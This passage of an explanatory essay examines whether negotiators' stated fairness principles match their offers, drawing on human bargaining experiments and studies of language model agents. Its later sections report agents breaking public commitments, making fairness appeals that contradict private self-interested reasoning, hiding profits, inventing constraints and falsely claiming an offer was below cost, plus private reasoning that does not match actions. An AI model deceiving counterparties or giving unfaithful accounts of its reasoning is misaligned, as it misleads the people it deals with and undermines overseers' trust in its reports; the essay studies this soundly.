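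Priorities were assigned at random, so players given water as their top priority had, on average, no greater real need for it than players given it as their lowest. Suppose 60 per cent of the first group said they needed water, compared with 15 per cent of the second. Apart from chance, the 45-point difference would be due to the assigned priorities.

Some of these claims may still be true. Players drew on their own camping experiences, and someone who says they need water because they go running may really be a runner. But the same person could probably have found an equally true reason for wanting firewood, so even a true reason may not be why they asked for water.

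A coded need appeal in CaSiNo shows that the player presented an item as needed while trying to get it. It doesn't show that the need caused the demand, or that the player believes resources should go to whoever needs them most. Coders applied the Self-Need label to 964 of the 4,615 utterances, but the players had prepared such arguments in advance, so the count doesn't show how often people would think of need without prompting.

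The corpus is better suited to studying how need arguments affect listeners. Chawla and colleagues noticed that some players were satisfied with poor scores because they thought their partner's arguments were justified.

The reasons players prepared can also be compared with what they said in the conversation. In the sample dialogue, one player had written that their group doesn't drink water often, but told the partner that water was "a little important to us too". The other had described food as a "mood booster" and later called it "essential" to the group's morale. The first change looks like a bargaining tactic, while the second may be ordinary exaggeration. But the players made up the written reasons for the exercise, so these comparisons show embellishment rather than departure from a sincere belief.

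### An argument need not be a confession

Negotiators sometimes give reasons that aren't their own motives. Suppose A believes in equality but knows that B believes in desert. In the computing example, A might say, "You think contributions should count, and I supplied two thirds of the units, so by your own standard I should have 80." B can check this argument without knowing what A believes. Even if A's later offers don't follow desert by any test, A hasn't misled B. A would have misled B by saying, "I've always believed that contributions should count."

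Coders can note whether the speaker claims to hold a principle or only applies the listener's. Many messages, such as "80 is fair because I supplied more", don't make this clear, so a mismatch between the stated reason and later offers doesn't prove deceit.

Welsh cites a dispute from 1984 about whether negotiators can use fairness arguments honestly. Roger Fisher and William Ury had advised people to negotiate using objective criteria, and James White criticised this as naive about how people bargain over a fixed sum. Fisher replied that two judges who disagree may cite law, precedent and evidence as honest grounds for a decision, not just to rationalise positions they hold for other reasons. The comparison shows that people can sincerely make conflicting arguments. But judges aren't supposed to have a stake in the case, and the experiments by Babcock's team and Konow suggest that a stake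 can distort even sincere judgements. Welsh adds that negotiators may not realise they are choosing between criteria.

There is also evidence that ideas of fairness influence offers and aren't only used to justify them. An experiment in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (2002) measured what negotiators felt entitled to because of earlier claims. This sense of entitlement affected their opening offers, their concessions and whether they reached agreement.

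In the sessions where Konow's participants were paid at the same rate but prepared different numbers of letters, dictators took 64.4 per cent of the money on average, although they had done only 51.6 per cent of the work. Those who had done more of the work also took more of the money, by about 0.68 of a percentage point for each additional percentage point of work. Self-interest raised the dictators' shares, but desert still influenced them. Across both kinds of session, 45 per cent of dictators took exactly the fair amount.

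### Does stating a principle bind the speaker?

Even an insincere reason could affect later offers if the listener remembers it. If A appeals to desert when A has contributed more, B can use the same argument later when B has contributed more.

Suppose A plays many games over 120 units, contributing 80 units in three quarters of them and 40 in the rest. If A can choose between equality and desert in each game, A can claim an average of 75 units. The average falls to 70 if A must always use desert, and to 60 if A must always use equality. A selfish negotiator would therefore still choose desert, but would have to ask for only 40 units in a quarter of the games. Having to keep to one principle limits self-serving selection, but it doesn't make the original choice of principle impartial.

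The evidence that people feel bound in this way is indirect. In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, people who judged the case before learning their roles were more likely to settle. Autor's notes suggest that it is easier to interpret evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. But these participants had committed themselves to a sum rather than a principle, and had given it to the researchers rather than their opponent.

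Konow cites psychological research suggesting that once people have justified a choice to themselves, the effects last. In one weight-loss study, they persisted for a year and may have grown. This supports the idea that people can become attached to their own justifications, but it doesn't show that they will keep following a fairness principle once it works against their interests.

Other results count against a strong binding effect. In Luhan and colleagues' study, participants answered questions about fairness beforehand, but most still departed from their own ideal when another paid better. However, their opponents hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't accuse them of inconsistency. A public statement might have a stronger effect.

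A direct test would have to separate the effect of making a principle public from the beliefs of the people who choose to state it. Researchers could ask every player to write a reason in the first game, then randomly deliver only half the messages and tell the players whether theirs had arrived. In the next game, they would swap the two players' contributions. Suppose players who had appealed to desert would now get 40 units under that principle but 60 under equality. If they demanded 50 on average when their partner had read their message and 58 when their partner hadn't, making the principle public would have lowered their demands by 8 units.

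Some players could then face a new partner who had never seen the message. If their demands stayed low, they probably want to be consistent for their own sake. If their demands rose again, their earlier restraint depended on the old partner's ability to hold them to what they had said.

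## What reasons do language model agents give, and do their offers follow them?

Language model agents often appeal to fairness when they bargain, even when researchers have instructed them only to maximise their own payoff. There is much less evidence on whether their offers follow these appeals. None of the studies described here coded appeals to equality, desert, need and efficiency in negotiations between models and then checked whether the agents' offers matched them. The closest studies counted all fairness appeals together, or compared public messages with private reasoning.

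### Fairness appeals in a resource game

Yao and colleagues had pairs of agents buy resources from a shared pool, such as ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold. Each agent had a budget of $18 and three private projects. An agent might earn 6 points each time it completed a project that needed two units of stone. In every round, each agent could send up to five messages before submitting its purchases, and it also wrote notes that the other couldn't see. If together they tried to buy more of a resource than the pool contained (an overdraw), neither earned anything.

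The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. They played 720 games of four rounds each. In a third of the games the agents' best plans were fully compatible, and in the rest they conflicted to some degree. Every model could find the best joint plan on its own when it had all the information, so poor results didn't come from an inability to calculate it. In the games with the most conflict, models paired with copies of themselves earned 63 per cent of the highest possible joint reward when they could exchange messages and 18 per cent when they couldn't.

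The table shows how often rounds with each outcome contained a fairness appeal or a broken commitment. The shares of the first two outcomes are estimates calculated from the other figures.

| Outcome | Share of all rounds (%) | With a fairness appeal (%) | With a broken commitment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint plan | about 53 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| Worse plan, no overdraw | about 32 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
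| Overdraw | 15.7 | 23.3 | 41.7 |
| All rounds | 100 | 17.4 | 17.1 |

Agents reached the best joint plan in about 36 per cent of the 502 rounds with a fairness appeal, compared with about 56 per cent of the others. The appeals may not have caused this difference, because agents probably talk about fairness more when they want the same resources, which is also when the best plan is hardest to reach. They reached it in about 31 per cent of rounds with the most conflict and 71 per cent of rounds with none. The labels for fairness appeals are also uncertain, because a model assigned them and Yao and colleagues checked it on only 40 rounds.

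Equal splits are a separate measure, based on purchases rather than messages. A round counts if both agents buy the same quantity of a shared resource. This happened in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those had suboptimal outcomes. If that figure includes overdraws, it is close to the 47 per cent for all rounds. If it excludes them, equal splits did worse than average, since about 32 per cent of all rounds ended in a worse plan without an overdraw. Claude split equally most often, in 15.9 per cent of rounds, and GPT-5 mini least often, in 10.7 per cent.

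Yao and colleagues don't report how often the appeals and the equal splits occurred together, although their codebook recommends comparing fairness language with final actions. In one excerpt, each agent proposes taking five units of silicon for the sake of fairness, and each then buys five. There were 360 equal splits and 502 rounds with an appeal, so at least 142 rounds with an appeal had no equal split. The agents in those rounds may still have acted on their reasons, because the tag for appeals also covers words like "balance" and "compromise". Yao and colleagues have released the transcripts, so other researchers could make the comparison.

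### A belief in equality or a shortcut?

In another excerpt, two agents each want six of the ten units of stone. One explains that six would let it complete a project twice. They settle on five each, which lets that agent complete the project only once. Neither has fully compared the alternatives, and five each is a safe answer for agents that don't know each other's needs.

Yao and colleagues tested this explanation with one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, by showing both agents the full details of each other's projects in 120 games. Suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds, or from about 24 rounds to 8. The drop suggests that the agents had been using the equal split as a shortcut, because agents committed to equal quantities would have kept dividing the stone equally after seeing the projects.

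The test doesn't rule out every kind of belief in equality, since an agent might care about equal points instead of equal units. Such an agent might split the stone equally when it knew nothing about the other's projects and unequally once it did. Researchers would need to check whether the two agents' rewards became more equal when the projects were visible. The extra information also didn't make the agents good at finding the best plan. They reached it in 50.0 per cent of rounds with the information and 52.9 per cent without it, and they were about twice as likely to repeat an inferior division unchanged when they had it.

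Models also tended towards a 50/50 split in the dictator games described in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), where the other side can't refuse. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen kept more for itself. Fear of rejection can't explain these results. More elaborate instructions made several models significantly more generous. The experiments varied the instructions, amounts and units, but not contributions or needs, so an agent that justifies an equal split in such a game may believe in equality, or may just have no reason to treat the two parties differently.

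Many other studies of models and fairness don't involve bargaining. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) points out that earlier research used models as planners dividing resources between other people. A model's recommendations for strangers are a poor guide to what it will demand for itself, just as Konow's dictators often treated strangers more equally than they had their own partners.

### Broken commitments

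In 17.1 per cent of all rounds and 41.7 per cent of overdraws, an agent publicly committed to a plan and then bought something else. The label applies when an agent makes a clear statement such as "I'm likely staying away from gold" and then buys gold without warning, even if the two agents had no agreement.

In one such round, an agent proposed taking two units of stone and eight of wood, leaving eight stone and two wood for its partner. It argued that this would avoid waste, and gave the same reason in its private notes. The partner accepted. When it was time to buy, the first agent worked out its purchase from scratch. It no longer mentioned the agreement in its notes, and it bought all ten units of wood. The partner had bought two units of wood, so neither earned anything.

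The agent had appealed to efficiency and made a proposal that followed that reason, but it did not keep to the proposal. Conversely, a cynical agent might argue for equality because equality suits it, and then buy exactly the five units it promised. When Yao and colleagues showed agents each other's projects, suboptimal equal splits fell by two thirds, but broken commitments fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent of rounds.

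Broken commitments still complicate any test of faithfulness, because researchers have to decide whether to treat the proposal or the purchase as the agent's offer. The direction of the change would help them decide, since an agent that had merely lost track of the agreement should sometimes buy less than it promised. In both of the broken agreements that Yao and colleagues reproduce at length, the agent bought more of the disputed resource than it had agreed to. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if agents consistently bought more across the full set of broken agreements, that would point to self-interest.

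### Public messages and private reasoning

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports the largest count of fairness claims that conflict with private reasoning. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own payoff and never mentioned fairness. In each turn the agent wrote a public message and a private explanation, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared them. It found a public appeal to fairness alongside purely self-interested private reasoning in 56.5 per cent of 13,023 turns. The table gives the average rate per negotiation for models playing copies of themselves.

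| Developer | Buyers (%) | Sellers (%) | Buyers' average share of total profit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39.1 | 39.1 | 40 |
| Google | 63.2 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 59.4 | 50.8 | 70 |

The classifier also found agents hiding their profits in 14.1 per cent of turns and inventing constraints in 9.4 per cent. The researchers call all these labels exploratory because they did not validate them against human labels.

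The private half of the comparison is hardly surprising, because an agent instructed to maximise profit will usually write about profit. The 56.5 per cent therefore mostly measures how often such agents also talk about fairness, and it doesn't show that their offers were unfair. A profit-seeking agent may propose an even split because it expects the other side to accept nothing less. Its offer would then match its stated rule, although its operative rule was self-interest.

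The last column of the table suggests that fairness talk is a poor guide to how agents divide the profit. Google's models had the highest rates of mismatch but divided the profit about equally on average, while Qwen buyers took 70 per cent. Buyers using Qwen3-Max, the largest Qwen model, took 91 per cent, and they took the same share when the researchers removed the messages and let agents exchange only numbers. The messages mattered more for some other models. Without them, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent for GPT-5 mini and fell from 51 to 46 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. But this test removed all messages, so it can't isolate the effect of fairness appeals.

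Private reasoning isn't always a reliable record of what produced an offer, either. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied ten models in three kinds of market, including one where a buyer and seller bargained over the price of a single item. In 13 of these negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price at which it would lose money. In 11 of the 13, it wrote in its private explanation that it should reject the offer.

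One of those buyers valued the item at 41.4. The seller asked for 70, and the buyer offered 32 and suggested finding "a fair middle ground". The midpoint of the two offers was 51, so the buyer would have lost money even by splitting the difference. The buyer then accepted 55, although in its explanation it calculated a loss of 13.6 and concluded that it should reject.

The order in which the agent had to write its answer may have contributed. Erdogan and colleagues' format put the decision first and the reasoning last, so the buyer may have written "accept" before its reasoning identified the loss. The format in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also put the public message before the private reasoning, whereas Yao and colleagues put the private notes first. An explanation written after an offer can't have influenced that offer. Even one written beforehand may be incomplete, because some models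 also reason before they fill in the required fields.

Sometimes an agent's actions fit its false public claim better than its private calculation. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4. It told the buyer, GPT-5.1, that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although in its private explanation it calculated a profit of 2.6. The buyer inferred from the claim that the cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer to 26 in the last round. The seller again said the offer was below its cost and refused, giving up a profit of 3.6. Someone who assumed that the seller would act on its private explanation would have predicted that it would accept.

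### False facts and false principles

The seller's claim about its cost was false, but it didn't concern a principle of fairness. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also reports that some models made up alternatives to the deal, with o4-mini doing so most. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training agents to earn more from bargaining made them stronger negotiators but less honest, according to a model judge that had all the facts.

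In the computing example, A could claim to need at least 70 units when it needs only 20. A coder should label this an appeal to need and record separately that the stated minimum is false. The false claim is good evidence that A wants more units, but it doesn't show what A thinks about need as a principle. An agent can also sincerely appeal to desert but be mistaken about who contributed more.

Some false reasons come from bad arithmetic. A seller in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* offered 45 units for $900 and described this as covering its costs, which were $1,350. This mismatch between offer and reason hurt only the seller. In the same study, one side accepted a loss in 19.2 per cent of agreements between the weakest group of models and in none between the strongest. Researchers who count every mismatch as misrepresentation will therefore overestimate how often weaker models mislead their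 partners.

Agents may also reason well and then fail to use the result. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents with information about their partner's preferences described them accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably use them to get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Similarly, an agent could describe B's need correctly, call it important, and still base its offer mainly on the first number in the conversation.

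### What is different about transcripts written by models?

Many of the reasons in a model's messages may come from its instructions. Yao and colleagues showed their agents a sample response whose private notes read "They might want gold. I should bluff." This example may be part of the cause of any bluffing that followed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the sellers' instructions suggested using messages to "negotiate, probe, or justify" and described the private field as the place for "true strategic thinking". Such wording could encourage fair-sounding messages and calculating explanations. It can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the buyers' instructions didn't include it, yet Qwen's buyers had a higher rate of mismatch than its sellers.

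When a person uses an agent to bargain, the agent's reasons may also come from that person's instructions. Someone who writes "We supplied most of the units, so get us a good share" has already appealed to desert, and the agent may only be repeating that appeal. Researchers should publish the full instructions and mark any reason that repeats them. They can also give the agent the facts as a plain list in random order, so that no principle gets special emphasis.

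Models can also appeal to several principles in one message. Agent A might write, "We contributed more, our users depend on this, and the units do more good with us, so 80 is fair." In the computing example, a demand for 80 fits only desert, but the three appeals together give some support to almost any demand. Coders should record all three. Researchers can then change the contributions, needs and benefits one at a time to find out which affects the demand.

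### Rerunning a negotiation with one fact changed

Researchers can rerun a negotiation with a language model agent from the same starting point, and the agent will have no memory of the first attempt. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) used this method in games where three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a different group. One representative asked for a plan, another put a single plan to a vote, and any of the three could veto it. If the vote failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

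In each of 60 games, Ali ran the proposer twice with the same payoffs and request. In one run, the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs. The number of games ending in a deal that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31. A proposer choosing at random among the four plans would have put such a deal to the vote in about 30 games.

Ali's games also show the limits of this method. The rerun shows that the count affected the choice but doesn't identify the rule behind it. The proposer may have started considering how the others would vote, or may simply have picked a plan marked with a 3. In one game, the proposer chose a plan worth 77 to its own group, 33 to the second and 71 to the third. This plan gave its own group the most points and also had the largest total, 181, so the choice fits both self-interest and efficiency.

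To identify which rule an agent's offers follow, researchers have to change facts that matter to some rules and not to others. The computing example needs the original version and three more that each swap one pair of values between A and B: their contributions (80 and 40 units), their minimums (20 and 70) or the points they gain from each unit (3 and 1). The table shows how many units A should receive under each rule.

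| Version | Equality | Desert | Need | Efficiency | Larger of equality and desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 35 | 100 | 80 |
| Contributions swapped | 60 | 40 | 35 | 100 | 60 |
| Minimums swapped | 60 | 80 | 85 | 100 | 80 |
| Benefits swapped | 60 | 80 | 35 | 20 | 80 |

The answer under equality is the same in every version, and the answer under each of the other three principles changes with exactly one swap. Researchers should use A's opening demand, before B has written anything, because B's messages would also change with the facts. Restarting in the middle of a conversation can also make A's own messages false, as when A has already written "I supplied two thirds of the units" and the contributions are then swapped.

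Each version needs many runs because a model's answers vary. If A's demands have a standard deviation of 10 units, 50 runs per version would estimate the difference between two versions to within about 4 units. That is precise enough to distinguish the 40-unit fall that desert requires from the 20-unit fall that self-serving selection would produce. The researchers should also run a version that changes only the order of the facts. If that alone moves A's average demand by 5 units, a 5-unit change in another version is weak evidence that A responded to the content of the facts.

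In every run, A gives a reason with its demand, and coders label the reason without seeing the demand. The table shows some possible results when the researchers swap the contributions.

| A's average demand, before and after | A's usual reason, before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80, then 40 | Desert, then desert | A's demands follow its stated rule. |
| 90, then 50 | Desert, then desert | A follows desert but adds 10 units. |
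| 80, then 60 | Desert, then equality | A chooses whichever of the two principles favours it. |
| 80, then 80 | Desert, then efficiency | Contributions don't affect A's demand, so the appeal to desert didn't explain it. |

An average demand of 60 after the swap might come from 25 runs at 40 and 25 at 80, in which case the model follows desert half the time and ignores contributions the other half. The researchers should therefore compare the demand in each run with the reason in the same message. As with people, they also need to repeat the test in a version where B can't refuse.

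They should also test several models, because changing the contributions might affect different models in opposite ways. When Erdogan and colleagues reran the trading games with exact information about the other side's values instead of just a ranking, GPT-6 Sol's joint gains fell from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum, while those of Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72 to 86 per cent.

A further rerun could test whether writing the reason affects the demand by having A give its reason first in half the runs and state its demand first in the other half. Suppose A appeals to equality equally often in both, but asks for 62 units on average when the reason comes first and 78 when it comes second. Giving the reason first would then be influencing the demand, while a reason given second would mostly be justifying a demand already made. The order might not make a difference, though. When Cosentino and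 colleagues made agents spell out what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer, individual turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.
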